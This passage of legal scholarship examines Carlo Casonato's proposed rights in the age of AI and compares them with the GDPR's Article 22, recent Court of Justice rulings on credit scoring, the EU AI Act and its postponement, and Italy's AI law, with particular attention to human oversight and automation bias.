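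The right to discontinuity responds to profiling. Recommendation systems rely on what Casonato calls a person's "historical self", the record of what they have watched, bought or read, so the systems keep offering more of the same, including political news. He wants people to have a right to leave this filter bubble and encounter something different. Fondazione Bruno Kessler's *For a Human-Centered AI* (2023), a report on a talk he gave, describes Netflix's "Surprise me" button as a timid attempt at this. The right thus covers influence as well as decisions. Simoncini (2026) also distinguishes between technology that decides and technology that persuades in *The Constitutional Dimension of AI*.

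Casonato does not apply discontinuity to credit, where it would be harder to satisfy because lenders have good reason to care about past behaviour, and OQ's score also depends on the past behaviour of other people. The most workable version would limit how long old debts count. The Court of Justice took a step in this direction on the day of the *SCHUFA* judgment, ruling in a companion case that credit agencies may not keep data on a discharged bankruptcy longer than the public register does.

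The right to a human environment is the vaguest of the rights Casonato proposes. He starts from the philosopher Luciano Floridi's idea that people build an "envelope" around machines to make them work well, such as sensors throughout a city. Casonato fears that cities and homes may come to suit AI better than the people who live in them, and he wants such envelopes only where people choose to put AI's performance first. A bank that closed every branch and accepted applications only through an app might be an example of what he fears. But he does not say who would owe this duty or what would breach it, so for now it is better understood as an aim for city planners and legislators than as a right OQ could enforce in court.

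Casonato also proposes a right to AI, which would give people access to the technology rather than protect them from it. Where the benefits are large and the risks small, he would invert Article 22 of the GDPR and give people a right to a decision that combines automated processing with human involvement. He relies on Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gives everyone the right to share in the benefits of scientific progress. Someone turned down by a prejudiced bank manager could then demand an automated assessment. In medicine, the 2026 breast-screening trial is the kind of evidence that would support such a claim. Casonato does not say whether the person's judgment or the system's output should prevail when they conflict, a question that becomes harder as the systems improve.

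### Article 22 and the courts

Article 22 of the GDPR is the closest existing law to Casonato's right to a human component. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A company may fully automate such a decision only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

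Casonato argues that the contract and consent exceptions undermine the right. He thinks the consent exception could remove most of the right's substance, since people consent to almost anything online. He pointed out in 2021 that the 1995 directive, which the GDPR replaced, had no consent exception.

Casonato's criticism leaves out the third paragraph of Article 22 of the GDPR. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The GDPR also requires consent to be freely given, so a lender that makes consent a condition of the loan may be unable to rely on it. The exceptions therefore turn a right to have a person involved from the start into a right to ask for one afterwards. That is a real loss, because many people will never ask, but the article still gives them some protection.

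*SCHUFA* strengthened Article 22 in a way Casonato had not discussed. The agency argued that it only supplied a score and that lenders made the decisions. If the Court of Justice had accepted this, OQ could not have got an explanation from anyone, because the agency would have had no duty to give one and the lender generally would not know how the agency had calculated the score. The Court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it. This partly answers the worry about the sheep effect, because if the score determines the outcome in practice, the agency cannot escape Article 22 by pointing to a bank employee who signs the refusal.

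The ruling has limits. As Verfassungsblog (2023) observes, the Court relied on the German court's statement that lenders almost always refuse applicants with low scores. An agency whose clients give real weight to other evidence could argue that its scores fall outside the article. The Court also left the contract and consent exceptions unchanged. The case depended on the exception for national law, and the Court left the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law met the conditions for that exception.

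The Court of Justice of the European Union came very close to Casonato's 2019 proposal on explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman called CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit too weak. The Court held that the GDPR gives people in her position "a genuine right to an explanation". A company cannot satisfy this right by handing over a complex formula or describing every step, and it cannot refuse to explain a system because it is complex. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on each side, so a simple appeal to secrecy like SCHUFA's would no longer be enough.

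The Court also suggested a practical answer to the objection that nobody can explain a black box. It may be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, a lender could tell OQ that she would have got the loan with €300 more in monthly income. It can find this out by running the system again with different inputs, even if nobody understands the steps in between. This is less than the account of the machine's logic that Casonato wants, and a lender could pick the comparison that makes it look best. But if the comparison showed that a different address would have changed the answer, OQ could start to build a discrimination claim.

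The right is also narrower than his, because it applies only to decisions that fall under Article 22, while he wants reasons for every decision that affects a person's legal position. CK's experience shows how hard the right can be to enforce. The information Dun & Bradstreet gave her indicated very good credit, which contradicted the refusal of a contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the company had not given her a proper explanation. More than five years later, she was still trying to have that ruling enforced.

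Soon afterwards, in November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The amendment would have let companies rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision instead. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that this would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise among the member states had dropped the change. The Commission's proposal also kept the consent exception, which Casonato criticises most.

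## How he judges the EU's AI Act

Most of the rights Casonato proposed need legislation, and the EU is better placed than Italy to bind companies that sell AI across Europe. The European Commission published a draft AI regulation on 21 April 2021. Casonato analysed it with Barbara Marchetti, an administrative lawyer at Trento, in *Prime osservazioni sulla proposta di regolamento dell'UE in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2021). They wrote the introduction and conclusion together. Casonato wrote the sections on flexibility, scope and human oversight, and Marchetti wrote those on the bans, testing and enforcement.

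### The 2021 proposal

The draft took a risk-based approach, with stricter rules for uses that could do more harm. It banned a few uses, such as manipulating people with subliminal techniques. It allowed high-risk uses, including those in hiring, credit scoring and the courts, if the provider (usually the company that develops the system) met requirements on data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. For chatbots and deepfakes, it mostly required only a notice that they were artificial, and it added no duties for most other systems.

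Casonato approved of this approach because AI is so varied. A system built on if-then rules is much easier to explain and control than a neural network. But that difference is a weak reason for the EU's choice, since the draft sorted systems by use, not technique. He gave a better reason in 2024, that the same kind of predictive system has very different consequences in farming, medicine and the courts.

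He particularly liked the provisions for keeping the law up to date, which resemble the "updateness" he had asked for in biolaw. The draft put the list of high-risk uses in an annex that the Commission could amend without a new law. It also required a review every five years and let member states set up sandboxes, in which companies test new systems for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. He hoped the results of these tests would inform the reviews.

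ChatGPT exposed a limit of these provisions before the law had passed. New uses can be added to a list, but a general-purpose model has no single use to add. Negotiators had to write a new category into the regulation itself, as Casonato, Marta Fasan and Marta Tomasi recount in *L'AI Act e la trasparenza, tra tracciabilità, spiegabilità e conoscibilità*, a chapter in a 2026 volume from CNR, Italy's national research council.

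Casonato also welcomed the draft's wide reach. It covered public offices as well as companies, and foreign providers whose systems produce results used in the EU. The final AI Act, adopted in 2024, kept this reach and allows fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover for banned uses. The maximum fine based on Facebook's 2019 revenue would have been almost $5 billion, compared with the €1 million the company was fined over Cambridge Analytica. Fines this large, if regulators impose them, partly answer Avbelj's doubt that old constitutional principles can restrain global companies.

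Marchetti's sections are more critical. She thought several of the bans were too vague. For example, public authorities could not score people's social behaviour if this led to "unjustified or disproportionate" treatment, and national authorities would have to decide what that meant. She expected their interpretations to differ and people to go to court over the differences.

She also pointed out that most providers of high-risk systems would check their own products. Toy makers in the EU can likewise attach the CE mark themselves, while a new medicine needs approval from a public authority. She granted that self-assessment is cheaper and quicker, and that the draft added monitoring after sale and outside checks for some biometric systems. Still, self-assessment fits poorly with Casonato's principle that no power may regulate itself. The final Act kept it for most high-risk uses, so a credit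 agency such as SCHUFA can assess its own scoring system.

In their joint conclusion, Casonato and Marchetti called the EU's decision to legislate courageous and the overall balance reasonable. They warned that the law's general clauses would need a broadly uniform interpretation across Europe.

### Who would overrule the machine

Casonato's analysis of human oversight starts from a disagreement about its purpose. Some want oversight only until engineers have dealt with opacity, errors and bias, after which machines could take over from imperfect humans. Others believe that medicine, justice and other sensitive work involve a responsibility that people cannot delegate. Casonato had defended this second view in 2019.

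He welcomed Article 14 of the draft because it spelled out what an overseer must be able to do. Overseers had to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice when it malfunctioned, interpret its output correctly and be aware of automation bias. They also needed the power to ignore or reverse a result and to stop the system. For remote biometric identification, two people had to confirm each match before anyone acted on it.

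Casonato thought a right to human review would remain a dead letter without such details, and he feared that Article 22 of the GDPR was already becoming one. He asked who would take the personal risk of rejecting a decision that most people regard as exact and impartial. This reluctance is the sheep effect (*effet moutonnier*), which Garapon and Jean Lassègue had described among judges. Prediction software pushes judges towards conformity, so they need more independence of mind than before just to do their job properly.

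He considered the powers in Article 14 a good defence against this, but did not think any article of law would be enough. He also wanted broad training in what AI can do and where it fails, and attention to professional ethics, so that overseers could depart from a result without fear. Article 26 of the final Act goes some way towards this by requiring deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

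An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre suggests that fear is only part of the problem. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions. The participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI system as one programmed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Those who decided without AI showed less gender bias, though their own prejudices still affected their choices.

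These participants could reject any recommendation without the blame a bank employee might face for a bad loan. The power to overrule a system is therefore not enough, even when using it carries little personal risk. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override a recommendation. This gives some support to Casonato's call for training, although the experiment did not test whether training works.

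Pellizzone, a constitutional lawyer at Milan, says the effectiveness of human oversight under Article 14 is presumed and has yet to be proven. Pellizzone still defends the article as a political and ethical choice not to give machines the last word when rights are at risk, however well or badly people supervise them. This is a good reason to keep a judge who answers for a verdict, but not to rely on a loan officer to detect bias.

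### His view of the adopted Act

Casonato has been more reserved about the final text. In an interview with Il Pensiero Storico (2024), he said that the risk-based approach allows, in principle, a proportionate division of responsibilities and is meant to protect basic rights without slowing innovation. But he thought the categories were so complex and the exceptions so numerous that no one could predict their practical effects. He called the Act more a starting point than a finishing line, and expected much to depend on the Court of Justice and on the Commission's willingness to change what does not work.

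He also overstated how easy the Act would be to change. He said the annexes contain both the high-risk uses and the banned practices, but the bans are in Article 5, which only the EU's legislature can amend.

His clearest complaint about fundamental rights in the interview concerns the environment. Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. Legislators considered adding an ecological criterion to this assessment but left it out, which Casonato regretted because large language models consume so much energy and water. He made the same criticism of the Italian government's AI bill, which at that point did not mention the environment.

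In December 2024 Casonato told FBK Magazine that high-risk systems need sound data, transparency and a person who is always responsible for the decisions. The last condition goes further than Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee a system but does not make a named person responsible for each decision.

In their chapter, Casonato, Fasan and Tomasi identify a possible loophole in Article 6. A system with a use on the high-risk list is exempt from the strict rules if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work. The provider judges whether this is so, and they fear that some providers will abuse the exception to avoid expensive duties. The danger is real but smaller than they suggest, because a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk. A credit agency that scores individuals, for example, could not use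 the exception.

The three authors trace other gaps to the Act's origins in product law. A researcher's duties, for example, depend on whether the AI is the object of the study or a tool for it, whether the system is already on the market and whether the tests take place in real-world conditions. When AI is only a research tool, few of the Act's transparency rules apply, and they hope that voluntary codes of conduct will fill the gap.

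Casonato's introduction to a forum in the *BioLaw Journal*, *AI Act: un dialogo multidisciplinare* (2025), describes both sides of the political dispute. Companies including Meta, Google and Siemens had criticised European regulation as fragmented and uncertain, and the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi had asked for a pause in the high-risk rules. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio supported the Act and said complying would not be a disproportionate burden. Casonato does not say which side he agrees with, and he gives no overall verdict in any of these texts on whether the Act protects fundamental rights well enough.

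### How his rights compare with the Act

The Act covers much of Casonato's list, but mostly through duties on companies and public offices. Only the explanation in Article 86 is a right that the affected person can claim.

| Casonato's right | Closest provision | Who must act | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| To an explanation | Article 86 | The deployer, if the affected person asks | Covers most listed high-risk uses, but only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to health, safety or fundamental rights; other laws may restrict it |
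| To know whether one is dealing with a machine | Article 50 | The provider, through the system's design | Not where it is obvious; exceptions for detecting and investigating crime |
| To a human component | Article 14 | The provider, with duties for the deployer in Article 26 | High-risk systems only; no individual right to human review |
| To non-discrimination | Article 27, with data rules in Article 10 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance | An assessment before first use; the people affected have no right to demand one |

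Article 86 of the Act would let OQ, the woman refused a loan in Germany after a poor SCHUFA score, ask the lender what part the AI system had played and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it applies even when an employee has made a real decision with the system's help. Article 86 is therefore closer to what Casonato proposed in 2019, though it leaves out many decisions he wanted to cover. If other EU law already gave her a right to an explanation, as the GDPR did for CK in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, she would have to rely on that law instead.

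Article 26 also closes a gap in his right to know about machines, which did not cover cases where a person deals with a human clerk who uses a machine. The article requires deployers to tell people when they use a listed high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

The Act requires less transparency than Casonato wanted in 2019, when he called for an understandable explanation of every important decision. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output. Casonato had already accepted this compromise in 2021, except for courts, because full transparency was technically impossible. He still wanted people to know at least the basic logic of any decision that a machine had partly made.

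The Act contains no equivalent of Casonato's proposed rights to discontinuity, to a human environment or to AI. The closest EU rule on discontinuity is in the Digital Services Act of 2022, which requires very large platforms to offer at least one recommendation feed that does not use profiling.

### The new timetable

The bans have applied since February 2025, and the duty to disclose chatbots since August 2026. The rules for listed high-risk uses were also due to apply in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, in August 2027. In November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed postponing both sets of rules. Parliament adopted its position on 26 March 2026, as Lattanzi (2026) notes in *Protezione dei dati personali tra AI Act e Convenzione quadro*. In May, Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to postpone the rules to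 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

OQ would therefore have to wait until the end of 2027 for most of these protections. Article 86 has not been postponed, but it applies only to systems classified as high-risk, so she probably could not use it earlier.

The agreement also added a ban on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Training, which Casonato considers essential to oversight, was also disputed. Article 4 requires companies to make sure their staff know enough about AI. The Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage such training.

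Casonato valued flexible law because revision lets rules keep up with technology, but the Omnibus shows that a procedure that makes rules easy to update also makes them easy to weaken. After heavy pressure from industry, the EU used it to postpone the Act's main protections before they had applied. His 2017 requirement of openness, under which rule-makers consult scientists and the public first, offers some protection, but only if legislators follow it when they are in a hurry.

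### What Italy added

Italy's AI statute, Law 132 of 2025, took effect in October 2025. Article 1 of the *Legge 23 settembre 2025* (2025) requires its provisions to be interpreted in line with the AI Act. The Italian law follows Casonato's distinction between replacement and assistance more closely than the Act does. In health care, AI may support prevention, diagnosis and the choice of treatment, but medical professionals must always make the decision. Patients have a right to know that AI is in use, though the law does not entitle them to an explanation of the AI's logic. The law also forbids using AI to restrict access to care on discriminatory grounds.

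Casonato and colleagues read the AI Act as excluding systems that health professionals use within the doctor–patient relationship, an area they place outside EU competence. On that reading, national rules matter especially in medicine. The reading is doubtful, because the Act classifies many AI medical devices as high-risk, as they note, and its duties for deployers apply to hospitals too. But the right to an explanation in Article 86 does not cover these devices, so patients would generally have to rely on other laws for such a right.

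The AI Act allows software that helps judges research and interpret facts or law, but classes it as high-risk. Law 132 reserves the decision itself to the magistrate, as Casonato wanted. It also leaves the Ministry of Justice to regulate AI for organising court work, and provides for training magistrates. But it gives no test for distinguishing a judge who has really decided from one who has signed a machine's draft, so the sheep effect could persist even though the law formally forbids replacing judges.

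### Rights or risks

Some Italian critics reject the risk-based structure that Casonato accepts. Toscano (2025), in *Oltre il risk based approach verso un costituzionalismo algoritmico sostanziale*, argues that this approach cannot protect fundamental rights effectively, ignores the black box, and "de-constitutionalises" rights, which stop being inviolable principles. During the negotiations on the Act, digital rights groups called on the EU to base regulation on rights rather than risks, according to Hermes Center's *Garantire i diritti nell'era dell'IA* (2026).

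Toscano's claim about the black box is too strong, since Articles 13 and 86 of the Act both deal with opacity, though neither forbids opaque systems. The argument about rights is harder to answer. Courts also limit rights by weighing them against other interests, but judges do so in public and give reasons. Under Article 9, the provider makes the first decision about whether its system's remaining risks, including those to other people's fundamental rights, are acceptable. Since Casonato holds that no power may regulate itself, he should be more critical of this than he has been.

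Two contributors to his 2025 forum defend the Act on constitutional grounds. Oreste Pollicino, of Bocconi University, sees a shift from balancing values to managing risk, but thinks this shift translates constitutional principles into more adaptable tools without giving them up. Simoncini finds constitutional principles in the Act itself, including transparency towards people who deal with machines and human oversight of high-risk systems. Both show that the Act has constitutional content, but neither shows that people will have a remedy if it fails to protect their rights.

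Negri, in *La dimensione costituzionale dell'IA*, raises more practical problems: uncertain interpretation, gaps in the rules and uneven governance. Marchetti had similar worries in 2021, as did Casonato in 2024. Guidelines and court rulings can reduce the uncertainty, but they can do little about uses that the high-risk list leaves out. Renting a home is not on the list, for example, so a landlord could use AI to rank applicants without owing them an explanation under Article 86, unless the system also assessed their credit. The Act expressly preserves data protection law, so the GDPR would still apply, but its Article 22 would help applicants little if the landlord really made the final choice.

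Casonato and Olivato (2024), in *AI Regulation in Europe*, found general agreement that comprehensive rules are worth having. Lawmakers could meet the critics' strongest objection by giving everyone a right to an explanation of any important decision in which AI played a part, while still using risk levels to decide how much testing and documentation a provider owes. Casonato's 2019 proposal pointed in this direction, because it made the right depend on how a decision affects a person, not on whether the system appears on a list.
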